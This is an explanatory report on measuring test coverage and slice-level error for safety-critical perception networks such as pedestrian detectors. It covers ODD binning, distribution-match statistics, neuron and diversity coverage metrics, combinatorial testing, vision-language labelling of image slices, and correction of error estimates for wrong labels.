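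### Conditions measured in numbers

Rain intensity, distance and the height of the sun are continuous, so engineers have to divide them into ranges, or bins, before they can measure coverage. Wide bins can hide gaps in coverage, but narrowing them increases the number of combinations to test. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests using narrower bins where a small change matters more for safety.

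Researchers at the German Aerospace Center used VerticalCAS as their test case, a network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are numbers instead of images, which makes the counting easy to follow. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32, and the time until the two aircraft are closest into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations of all three. One rule removes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. For instance, with ten seconds left and a top vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, it removes differences above about 630 feet. Another rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the rules leave 76,416 combinations.

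Nearly two million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The simulations had a different purpose, and each simulated flight produced many similar rows. Camera data have the same weakness, because a million video frames from a few drives may cover very few combinations.

Stefani and colleagues state that their rules discard no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close, but less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart, because a faulty network could command a climb that steers the aircraft back towards each other. Excluding those encounters assumes that the network behaves well in them, which is what needs to be tested. Leaving out empty streets because they contain no pedestrians to miss would be the equivalent mistake for a pedestrian detector, since the test set could then never reveal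 false detections on those streets.

Some measures don't use bins. One takes the smallest convex shape that encloses all the data points and compares its volume with that of the ODD, but it ignores holes in the data. If the only dimension is the height of the sun, and all the images come from noon and midnight, the shape includes dusk even though no image was taken then. Another measure draws a sphere around each data point and counts the space inside the spheres as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. Kernel density estimation spreads each point out into a smooth hump and adds the humps together to estimate how densely the data fill each region. Stefani and colleagues report that this method works better with many dimensions and can locate thinly covered regions.

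All these methods describe the inputs, but two inputs that look different to an engineer may produce nearly the same activity inside the network. This is one reason other researchers measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons or neuron patterns that the tests activate.

### Do the frequencies match those on the road?

A test set can cover every pair of conditions and still consist mostly of snow scenes. It is representative if each condition is about as frequent in the data as it will be in operation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a procedure that begins with a target distribution for each dimension. The best source is records from real operation. If there are none, developers use, in order of preference, simulations, assumptions based on physics, or expert opinion, and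 they document the choice.

The traditional way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *np*ᵢ)² / (*np*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of images, *O*ᵢ is the number in bin *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that the target assigns to that bin. Suppose the target for time of day is 60% day, 15% dusk and 25% night, and the data contain 61%, 15% and 24%. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.57, well below 5.99, the usual limit for three bins, so the data pass. With 100,000 images and exactly the same percentages, χ² is 57 and the data fail.

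The test is working as intended. It checks whether the data could be a random sample from the target distribution, and with enough images it detects differences far too small to matter. It also assumes that samples are independent, but successive rows from one simulated flight are not. For the collision-avoidance data, the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as the target required.

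Stefani and colleagues therefore use two measures of how large the difference is. One is Cramér's V, √(χ²/*n*), which does not grow with the number of images. In the time-of-day example it is 0.024 for both dataset sizes, and they rate anything below 0.10 as excellent.

However, the V values they report probably need correcting. They give 0.0013 for the time to closest approach. With at most 1.97 million samples, the formula would then give a χ² of about 3, but with 100 bins the test rejects a match only when χ² exceeds 123. Elsewhere they say V is also adjusted for the number of bins, and an extra division by √99 would explain much of the discrepancy. Undoing that division would raise the V for altitude from 0.17, which they rate as good, to about 1.7, far above their failure threshold of 0.40.

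The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the share of the data in bin *i*. It reacts strongly where the target expects data and there are hardly any. Suppose snow should make up 2% of the images. If it makes up 1%, *D* is about 0.004. If there is no snow at all, the formula would give infinity, so Stefani and colleagues replace an empty bin's zero with one in a million. *D* is then about 0.18, which is moderate on their scale. The replacement value is arbitrary, and one in a billion would give 0.32, or poor.

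They avoid relying on this choice by requiring at least one sample in every bin before either measure counts, but this is a weak requirement. Suppose only one of 100,000 images shows snow, when the target is 2,000. *D* is then 0.13 and V is 0.14, both "good" on their scales, so the data would pass if the standard is "good". A rare condition contributes little to an overall measure of mismatch, even if a detector is most likely to fail in that condition. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a useful criterion needs a minimum number of samples per bin and stricter limits for dimensions that matter more for safety.

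Altitude in their own data shows the opposite problem. The values spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled about 90% of the bins, but most lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much wider. *D* was 1.04, a clear failure. But the target was an expert assumption, and Stefani and colleagues say that real encounters do cluster at small altitude differences, so the failure may reflect a flaw in the target as much as one in the data.

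Developers also compare each dimension separately with its target. Suppose 25% of the pedestrian detector's images should be at night and 20% in the rain. A test set could match both figures without including any images of rainy nights. Pairwise coverage would reveal that gap, so they need both kinds of check.

### Coverage objectives in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put both checks into its guidance on machine learning. The guidance would not apply to a car, but it shows what a regulator may want to see. Stefani and colleagues identify four relevant items in the 2024 version:

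| Item | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State the quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness |
| DM-07-2 | Show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
| LM-16 | Cover pairs of ODD parameters |

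None of these sets a numerical threshold. For DM-07-2, the guidance names the chi-squared test, which failed on the large simulation data. The meaning of "complete" is also open to interpretation. The VerticalCAS study requires every full combination, which is conceivable with three dimensions. For a camera network with 20 dimensions, a developer could hope to cover pairs or perhaps triples at most.

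The objectives are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the guidance for ten weeks of comments. It extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

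EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. That month, Ryan (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

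## Whether a higher coverage score means more faults found

A coverage score is useful evidence only if test sets with higher scores expose more faults. A fair comparison needs sets of equal size, because adding images tends to raise both the score and the number of errors found. Most such experiments concern neuron coverage, an early measure based on neuron activations inside the network instead of on the operating conditions.

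### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. This does not work for a neural network, because every image runs through the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017), a paper by Kexin Pei and colleagues, introduced a substitute:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test image) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold *t*, often after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. Pei and colleagues tried the measure on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and found that all 10,000 test images together covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. They concluded that neuron coverage measures a test's thoroughness far better than code coverage does.

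However, the score depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a set of 100 images covered 95% of the neurons in a 56-layer network for colour photographs at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues reached 100% at a threshold of 0 with 800 images that all showed the same digit. A score below 100% is also hard to interpret, because a neuron that never activates may indicate a gap in the tests or may be one the network doesn't need.

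Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether coverage correlates with faults by using adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error. They added a term to two standard attacks that rewards activating more neurons, varied its weight, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded. Only two of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same network and attack, for which the correlation was 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 but −0.67 at a threshold of 0.

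Raising coverage also skewed the tests. In one trial, researchers took 300 images, 30 of each digit, that the network read correctly and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then read 45% of them as an 8, up from 10%.

The experiment's design partly explains the negative correlations. An attack that also has to activate more neurons is less able to cause errors, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. The experiment is good evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about how coverage relates to faults on ordinary photographs.

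Two earlier papers, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) and *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the number of misclassified images when the images were unaltered. According to the 2019 paper, researchers' early success in finding faults, which they had credited to high coverage, probably came from the search for adversarial images.

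Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) studied the case closest to the pedestrian detector in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on crowded scenes. Then they altered images from a reserved set of about 5,000 and kept those on which average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, dropped to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter version). Some runs also required the altered image to have higher neuron coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector with the images they kept.

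| Altered images used for retraining | Gain on adversarial images, with coverage condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in brightness, sharpness, position and so on | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial attacks | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The gains are relative to the original detector. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report no significant difference, and with only two networks in each group without the condition, the small advantage for leaving it out means little. (The condition can only remove images, so those networks may also have had more to learn from.)

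They also measured the original detector, whose average precision was 43% on clean test images and 25% on versions degraded by artificial corruptions. The degraded images exposed far more errors, but neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was slightly lower on them, at 63.7% compared with 64.8% on the clean images.

Later measures were designed to fix problems with neuron coverage. One of them, NLC, introduced in 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that more testing can then lower the score. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors responded by ignoring any image that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the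 images, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults it finds. They rightly argue that a test set of only extreme cases would be poor, because it can expose many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested. But a developer who cites high coverage in a safety case wants the reader to infer from the passed tests that few faults remain. That inference fails if covering a fault well does not make it easier to find.

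### Diversity of image features

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared neuron-based measures with one that ignores the tested network altogether. They ran each image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large collection of photographs, and took a list of numbers (a feature vector) from one of its late layers. For a test set whose feature vectors form the rows of a matrix *V*, geometric diversity is

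*G* = det(*V V*ᵀ),

the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, *G* is sin²θ. It is 1 at a right angle, 0.03 at ten degrees, and 0 if the images have identical features.

They grouped misclassified images by their VGG-16 features and by their correct and predicted labels, and counted each group as one fault, because a developer learns little more from a hundred errors with the same cause than from one. This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check whether the groups had different causes, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. Average accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to 67% and 69% for the two networks, compared with 28% and 30% on other groups, so the groups do seem to capture partly separate causes.

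The main experiment used six pairings of a network with a data set, mostly of digits, clothes and small photographs. For each pairing they drew 60 random test sets of 100 images, then 60 sets of 200, and likewise for 300, 400 and 1,000. This makes 30 configurations, all with sets of equal size. In each one they calculated the rank correlation between a measure and the number of faults found:

| Measure | What raises the score | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
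|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Images with dissimilar features | 30 |
| Standard deviation | Features that vary widely | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | Reaching more sections of each neuron's usual range | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | More neurons being among the most active in their layer | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | A wider spread of how improbable the activity is, given the training data | 3 |
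| Neuron coverage | More neurons above the threshold | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs outside the range seen in training | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above that range | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | A wider spread of distances from the training data's activity | 0 |

The seven neuron-based measures together had 18 significant results out of 210. Geometric diversity clearly did better, but its correlations were modest, typically between 0.25 and 0.37. A rank correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank, so the more diverse of two test sets would often find fewer faults.

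The results for geometric diversity are also more consistent than expected. With 60 test sets per configuration, a true correlation of 0.3 should produce estimates that vary by about 0.12 in either direction, and roughly one in three should miss significance. The neuron-based measures vary about that much, but geometric diversity reached significance all 30 times, with estimates in a narrow range. This result should be replicated.

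VGG-16 features are used both to measure diversity and to help define the faults, so a set that spreads widely in this feature space may include images from more fault groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a related effect by grouping all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and found that sets with images from more of these groups did not contain more faults. That is some reassurance. But in preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images, so the positive result depends on how one counts faults.

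### Coverage over learned features

Slice coverage requires a person to list the dimensions, whereas *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) learns them with a variational autoencoder. This neural network compresses each training image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from it. On a dataset of simple shapes, it reduced the 4,096 pixels of each 64 × 64 image to six numbers. Five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth carried no information.

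To score a test set, Dola and colleagues first use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to discard images unlike the training data. They convert the remaining images to learned numerical features, divide each feature's range into bins, and calculate t-way coverage over the bins. They report that test sets with higher coverage contain more inputs that reveal faults, and that the measure is more sensitive to differences between test sets than neuron-based coverage is. Taejoon Byun and colleagues earlier proposed a similar measure over learned features.

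This is better evidence for combinatorial coverage than anything the neuron-based measures have produced, but developers would find it hard to use for an operational design domain (ODD). The learned numbers rarely have names, so developers could not tell from a missing combination of the fourth and ninth numbers that they need photographs of cyclists at dusk. The OOD detector that filters test images may also hide gaps. If the training images include almost no wheelchair users at night in snow, the detector may discard a test image of one as unrealistic, and the score would then not reflect the gap.

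In a 2022 paper, Tyler Cody and colleagues calculated simple features directly from MNIST digits. They reported that combinatorial coverage could identify test sets on which networks do worse and training sets that make networks more robust. They also rebutted critics of combinatorial coverage. Their approach measures inputs and outputs instead of neurons, so the poor record of neuron coverage is not direct evidence against it. However, MNIST digits appear on a plain background with no weather, traffic or occlusion, so these results are weak evidence that the approach would work on street scenes.

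### Failures that remain after a suite has passed

A safety case needs to cover what can still go wrong after every selected test has passed. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured this by running all the tests that a smaller suite would have skipped. They studied models that answer questions about images, such as what colour an object is. They disturbed each image in five ways, including blur and noise, and each question in five ways, including typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single disturbances and 400 pairs of one image and one text disturbance. Four models each answered 1,500 questions under every condition, for a total of about 2.6 million answers.

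Two of the models, both Qwen, answered 540 and 658 questions correctly with no disturbance and under each of the 40 single disturbances. They got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of disturbances. But they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, so an average over all tests would have made them look almost perfect.

Testing only the strongest disturbances still missed failures. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed at some other strength. For one question that passed all the strongest combinations, slight blur and slightly garbled text were each harmless alone but together changed the answer from "black" to "brown". When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests on the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, so chance variation explains few of these failures.

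They also compared ways to choose 25 combined tests per question:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% and 44% |
| To cover every pair of values | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% and 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% and 80% |

The pairwise tests covered four factors: the two kinds of disturbance and the strength of each. They found more vulnerable questions than random tests did, which is direct evidence that combinatorial coverage helps for the same testing effort. But they missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions despite a pairwise score of 100%, and simply starting with the strongest disturbances worked better. The percentages will not apply to a car, because these models are not pedestrian detectors and blur combined with typing errors is not a slice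 of an ODD.

### Why one example of each pair is not enough

The case for pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where most known faults depend on only one or two inputs. If a program crashes whenever a customer pays by voucher and ships abroad, any test with those two values reveals the fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that inputs that exercise the same part of a program either all fail or all pass.

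"Night and rain" does not determine an image in this way. Two photographs can share both values but differ in the person's coat, posture and background, and a detector may find one person and miss the other. If it misses 30% of pedestrians on rainy nights, a single rainy-night image has a 70% chance of passing. In the Bosch example, where 21 tests covered all 321 pairs, each pair appears about three times on average. Three independent images would all pass with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and the suite would then achieve full pairwise coverage without revealing the weakness.

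A failure also does not show which pair of values caused it. With ten dimensions, each image contains 45 pairs, and any of them could be responsible, or none, because even a good detector occasionally misses someone. A software tester can look for the cause by changing one input and rerunning the test. This is not possible with a photograph of a wet street, although a simulator or an image generator can produce nearly the same scene without rain.

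The list of dimensions may omit some factors that affect failure. Wan and Wang found that questions with two or more failures were about five times as common as they would be if every question had the same risk of failure. Some combinations of image and question are apparently fragile for reasons other than the type and strength of the disturbance.

How often a combination appears also matters during training, since a network learns from repeated examples and may learn nothing from a combination that occurs once. In a 2025 pilot study with conventional machine-learning methods, Erin Lanus and colleagues at Virginia Tech and NIST made some combinations of values much more common than others in the training data. This skew sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not reliably remove the effect. A developer therefore can't predict from coverage counts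 alone whether a more evenly balanced training set will give a better network.

### The evidence on slices described in words

Mallak and Maalouf's driving simulations showed that the conditions in an ODD affect performance. An empty slice is therefore a definite gap in the evidence, whether or not higher coverage generally means more faults found.

The satellite-image comparison in Kuhn's slides is more relevant, but it was about gaps in the training data, not how well a test set finds faults.

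A developer of the pedestrian detector would want to claim that, among test sets of equal size, those covering more pairs of weather, light, road user and occlusion values expose more distinct weaknesses. None of the experiments described here tests this claim. A developer could test it by training several detectors with a known weakness, for example by removing nearly all cyclists in snow from the training images. The developer would then draw many test sets of equal size, with different levels of pairwise coverage, from a large labelled collection and count how often the sets at each level reveal the planted weakness. Planted weaknesses may be simpler than natural ones, so the developer should repeat the count with weak slices found by an automated search.

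## Labelling test images and estimating the error in each slice

To measure how often a detector fails on rainy nights, developers first need to know which test images show a rainy night. They get these slice labels from recording metadata, human annotators, or vision-language models, which are neural networks that answer written questions about images. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, which put images' results in the wrong slice.

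### Where slice labels come from

A recording car stores the time and its position. Software can calculate the height of the sun from these, and a map adds the type of road. Such labels take almost no effort to produce, but they describe the place and the hour instead of the image, so they miss a dirty lens or a broken street lamp. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, used timestamps to sort wildlife photographs into day and night for training. They counted 10:00 to 18:00 as day and 23:00 to 04:00 as night, which avoids dusk, but still report some wrong labels. Records can also be wrong in driving data. The same study inspected images from BDD100k, a large collection of driving images, that were recorded as daytime but that a labelling model had marked as night, and most did show night scenes.

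Human annotators can judge properties that metadata leave out, such as how much of a person is hidden, but they cost more and need an exact definition of every value. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, compared a vision-language model's answers with the weather labels of an existing data set. Of 200 frames labelled "clear", the model classified 53 as "snow", and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. Apparently the data set's label referred to falling snow, while the model's answer referred to snow on the ground. Either definition would work for a slice, as long as everyone uses the same one.

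People also make ordinary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each short question to four people, and 84% of individual answers to the visual questions were right. The team wrote the questions to make AI models fail, so annotators would surely do better at telling day from night.

Vision-language models are cheap enough to label every image, and for some dimensions they are very good. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a model called Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with human annotators on the time of day in all 7,450 driving frames, and on the weather in 83.57%. Yoo and colleagues tried the same model on 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day:

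| Weather according to the data set | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model did not have to distinguish light fog from dense fog, since "fog" counted as correct for both. A developer who used the model to build the slice "light fog at night" would find 9 of 100 such frames. Two other models found 4 and 5. An average agreement of 84% therefore does not show how accurate the labels are in a rare slice.

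Labels for finer details need more care. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, collected ten images for each of 232 things an operational design domain (ODD) might mention, from lane markings to hail. GPT-4o named the right concept in 40% of the images when it chose from one long list, and in 73% when it had separate instructions for signs, markings, weather and so on, each with criteria to work through. Asking the model to reconsider its answers made it worse (36%). Ünal and colleagues conclude that such models are usable for offline work with human oversight but not as an onboard monitor.

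### How well current models see

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent ones on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter measure requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. On the visual families, GPT-6.2 Astra met this standard 90% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 77% and Claude Fable 5.2 62%.

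These figures understate how well the models would label ordinary street scenes, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and most of these were misjudged positions or directions and wrong counts. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort improved its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. So today's models can probably be trusted to judge whether an image shows day or night, but much less to judge whether an object is more than half hidden, which is the dimension a pedestrian detector's developers may care about most.

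Repeating the question only partly helps. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its recorded tries, and voting among repeated answers cannot correct those. Using several different models also has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures.

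*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports worse results. People can solve all 2,876 of its visual questions, while the best of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly in at least one of three tries. The two tests use different models and questions, so their figures don't contradict each other, but neither supports skipping human checks.

Models can also check labels that people have made. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), which uses two driving data sets, reports that models without special training are effective at finding objects with the wrong class but weak at finding boxes in the wrong place. This weakness matters for the detector's score as well as for the slices, because a badly drawn box can make a correct detection look like a miss.

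### Correcting the error rate for wrong labels

The developer can have a person check a random sample of the labels, estimate how often the labels are wrong, and correct the network's error rate in each slice accordingly. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive the correction in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*.

Let *a* be the share of images labelled "in slice" that really belong to the slice, and *b* the share labelled "not in slice" that really don't. These are the precisions of the two labels. Let *E* be the network's true error rate in the slice and *R* its error rate on all other images. The images labelled "in slice" are a mixture of the two groups, and so are the images labelled "not in slice". The error rates the developer observes are therefore

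*o*₁ = *aE* + (1 − *a*)*R* for images labelled "in slice",

*o*₀ = (1 − *b*)*E* + *bR* for images labelled "not in slice".

Multiplying the upper equation by *b* and the lower one by (1 − *a*), then subtracting, removes *R* and leaves

*E* = [*b* *o*₁ − (1 − *a*)*o*₀] / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.95, and the detector misses 31.6% of the pedestrians labelled "in slice" and 6.3% of the others. Then *E* = (0.95 × 0.316 − 0.4 × 0.063) / 0.55 = 0.275 / 0.55 = 0.50, so the detector misses half of the pedestrians in this slice, compared with the raw figure of 31.6%. The same equations give *R* = 0.04. Wrong labels nearly always make a hard slice look less hard, because they mix easy images into it.

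The denominator, *a* + *b* − 1, measures how well the labels separate the two groups. If *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7, an image has a 30% chance of belonging to the slice whichever label it has, so the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about the slice. When the denominator is close to zero, the formula magnifies random fluctuations in the data, so Gannamaneni and colleagues discard such slices.

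The precisions are also estimates. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per label, and with that many, a measured precision of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06. The corrected error in the example would be 0.55 if *a* were really 0.54, and 0.46 if it were 0.66.

### When labels and detector fail together

The equations use a single error rate *E* for everyone in the slice, whether or not the label was right. This is the independence assumption, that the network fails equally often on correctly and wrongly labelled images within the slice, and likewise outside it. The assumption could be wrong for a person in deep shade, who is hard both to label and to detect.

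Suppose the detector misses 30% of the slice members that are labelled correctly, 70% of those that are labelled wrongly, and 4% of everyone else. Suppose also that *a* and *b* are unchanged and the labels find 60% of the slice's true members. The true error in the slice is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%. The observed rates are 19.6% and 7.3%, from which the formula gives an estimate of 29%. This is closer to the true error than 19.6% but still far too low. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms that would make the result exact, but they leave them out in practice because using them requires knowing how the error differs between correctly and wrongly labelled images, which takes too much human checking to find out.

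Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data in which they generated the wrong labels at random. The corrected error rates were close to the true ones or somewhat too high, even with poor labels. But random label errors satisfy the assumption by construction, so their test on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces is more interesting. The network had to classify each photograph as showing a person. It was right 94% of the time and often failed on people in hats, probably because it classified the hat. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, supplied labels such as "hat" and "female". The photographs also came with human labels, which the researchers treated as the truth.

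For women with hats, the observed error was 0.38, the corrected error 0.61 and the true error 0.69. The correction came much closer to the true error even though at least 60% of CLIP's labels in this slice were wrong, since CLIP had put 7,393 images in a slice that really has 2,947. Across the seven slices that ranked worst after correction, it reduced the average distance from the true error from 0.16 to 0.10. However, it overestimated the error in the other six. For people with hats who weren't smiling, it gave 0.60, when the true error was 0.45 and the observed error 0.36. This is probably because a conspicuous hat makes it easier for CLIP to label the image correctly and harder for the network to detect a person. The dependence between CLIP's errors and the network's would then have the opposite sign to the one in the deep shade example.

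Gannamaneni and colleagues regard overestimating a slice's error as the safer mistake. That is reasonable when deciding which slices to examine further, but overestimates also lead developers to collect data for weaknesses that may not exist, and the estimates for a new data set could be too low instead.

### What the method found in pedestrian networks

They then applied it to three networks that detect people in street or railway scenes. CLIP labelled cropped pictures of single pedestrians, and humans checked 60 crops for each label. Small pedestrians were too blurred to label reliably, so the results do not cover people far away. The results also cover only missed people, because a false detection contains no person to label.

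| Images | Average error | Weakest slice among the top five | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, streets | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22% |
| Cityscapes, streets | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10% |
| RailSem19, railways | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

All five of the worst BDD100k slices contain the value "not blurry", which is odd because sharp images ought to be easier. Only 48% of the crops labelled "not blurry" were really sharp, and 71% of those labelled "blurry" were really blurry. The correction's denominator is therefore 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which magnifies differences about fivefold, so the sharpness finding may well be an artefact. Occlusion is a more credible weakness because its label came with the data set instead of from CLIP.

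In Cityscapes, dark skin appears in all five slices. If the detector misses dark-skinned pedestrians several times as often as others, that is a serious defect. But only 55% of the crops labelled "dark skin" had the right label. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that many of the scenes are grey in tone, so CLIP may have given the label to people in poor light, whom the network also tends to miss. The two explanations call for different new training images. The slice has about a thousand crops, few enough for people to relabel by hand, which would show which explanation is right more reliably than a formula would.

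The method evidently estimated an error rate of 110% for RailSem19 and cut it off at 100%, since adding the reported gap of 0.46 to the average error gives 1.10. The reported 100% is therefore not a measured error rate. The impossible estimate is still useful because it shows that the precisions are off, the sample is too small or the independence assumption has failed.

### Filling an empty slice

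No correction helps when a slice contains no images, but the developer can record some or look for them in existing datasets. Yoo and colleagues counted 647 papers since 2012 that introduced driving data from real roads, covering nearly 50 countries. Researchers hardly use most of these datasets. Yoo and colleagues took their 800 weather frames from one of them. Borrowed images usually come from a different camera at a different height, and small changes in a sensor's position can noticeably reduce performance. If the detector does badly on borrowed fog images, the developer has to work out whether the fog or the camera caused the errors. One way to check is to run the detector on clear-weather images from the same dataset.

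A simulator produces exact labels, because the developer sets the weather and places the child in the road. But a rendered street differs from a photograph, so some failures and some successes will be due to the rendering.

Image generators offer something in between by altering real photographs. Hashemi and colleagues at the software company Kitware tested whether generated night images can stand in for real ones. They checked whether a tester with hardly any real night images would pick the better of two networks. In each pair, one network had trained only on day images and the other on both day and night images. The networks had to decide whether an animal was present in wildlife photographs and detect objects in images from BDD100k. The wildlife test set had 864 day images and the BDD100k test set had 1,000, but each had only 100 night images.

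The generator CycleGAN-Turbo turned day photographs into night ones to fill the gap. It keeps the scene as it is, so the existing boxes and labels remain usable. The wildlife scores below are F1, which is high only if a network finds most animals with few false alarms. The driving scores are average precision, averaged over the kinds of object. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Wildlife, trained on day | Wildlife, day and night | Driving, trained on day | Driving, day and night |
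|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Generated night | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Original test set, few night images | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Original plus generated night | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| Original plus real night | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

With the original test sets, a tester would have picked the networks that had never trained on night images. Adding generated images reversed the choice for both wildlife and driving, as adding real ones did. The day-trained wildlife network fails almost completely at night, and the generated images reveal this failure. The differences for driving are much smaller, some only 0.005, and the study gives no margins of error for them.

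A further experiment makes the driving result harder to interpret. Hashemi and colleagues swapped the two generators, so that the one trained on wildlife photographs, where night images are grey infrared pictures, altered the driving scenes. Their statistical checks showed that these images matched real night driving poorly. Yet the detectors scored 0.366 and 0.409 on them, about as close to the real night scores as with the proper generator. Perhaps any alteration that removes fine detail lowers detection scores by about this much, in which case the match with real night driving is partly luck. On the wildlife data, the swapped generator gave scores of 0.282 and 0.341, far from the real night scores of 0.073 and 0.445.

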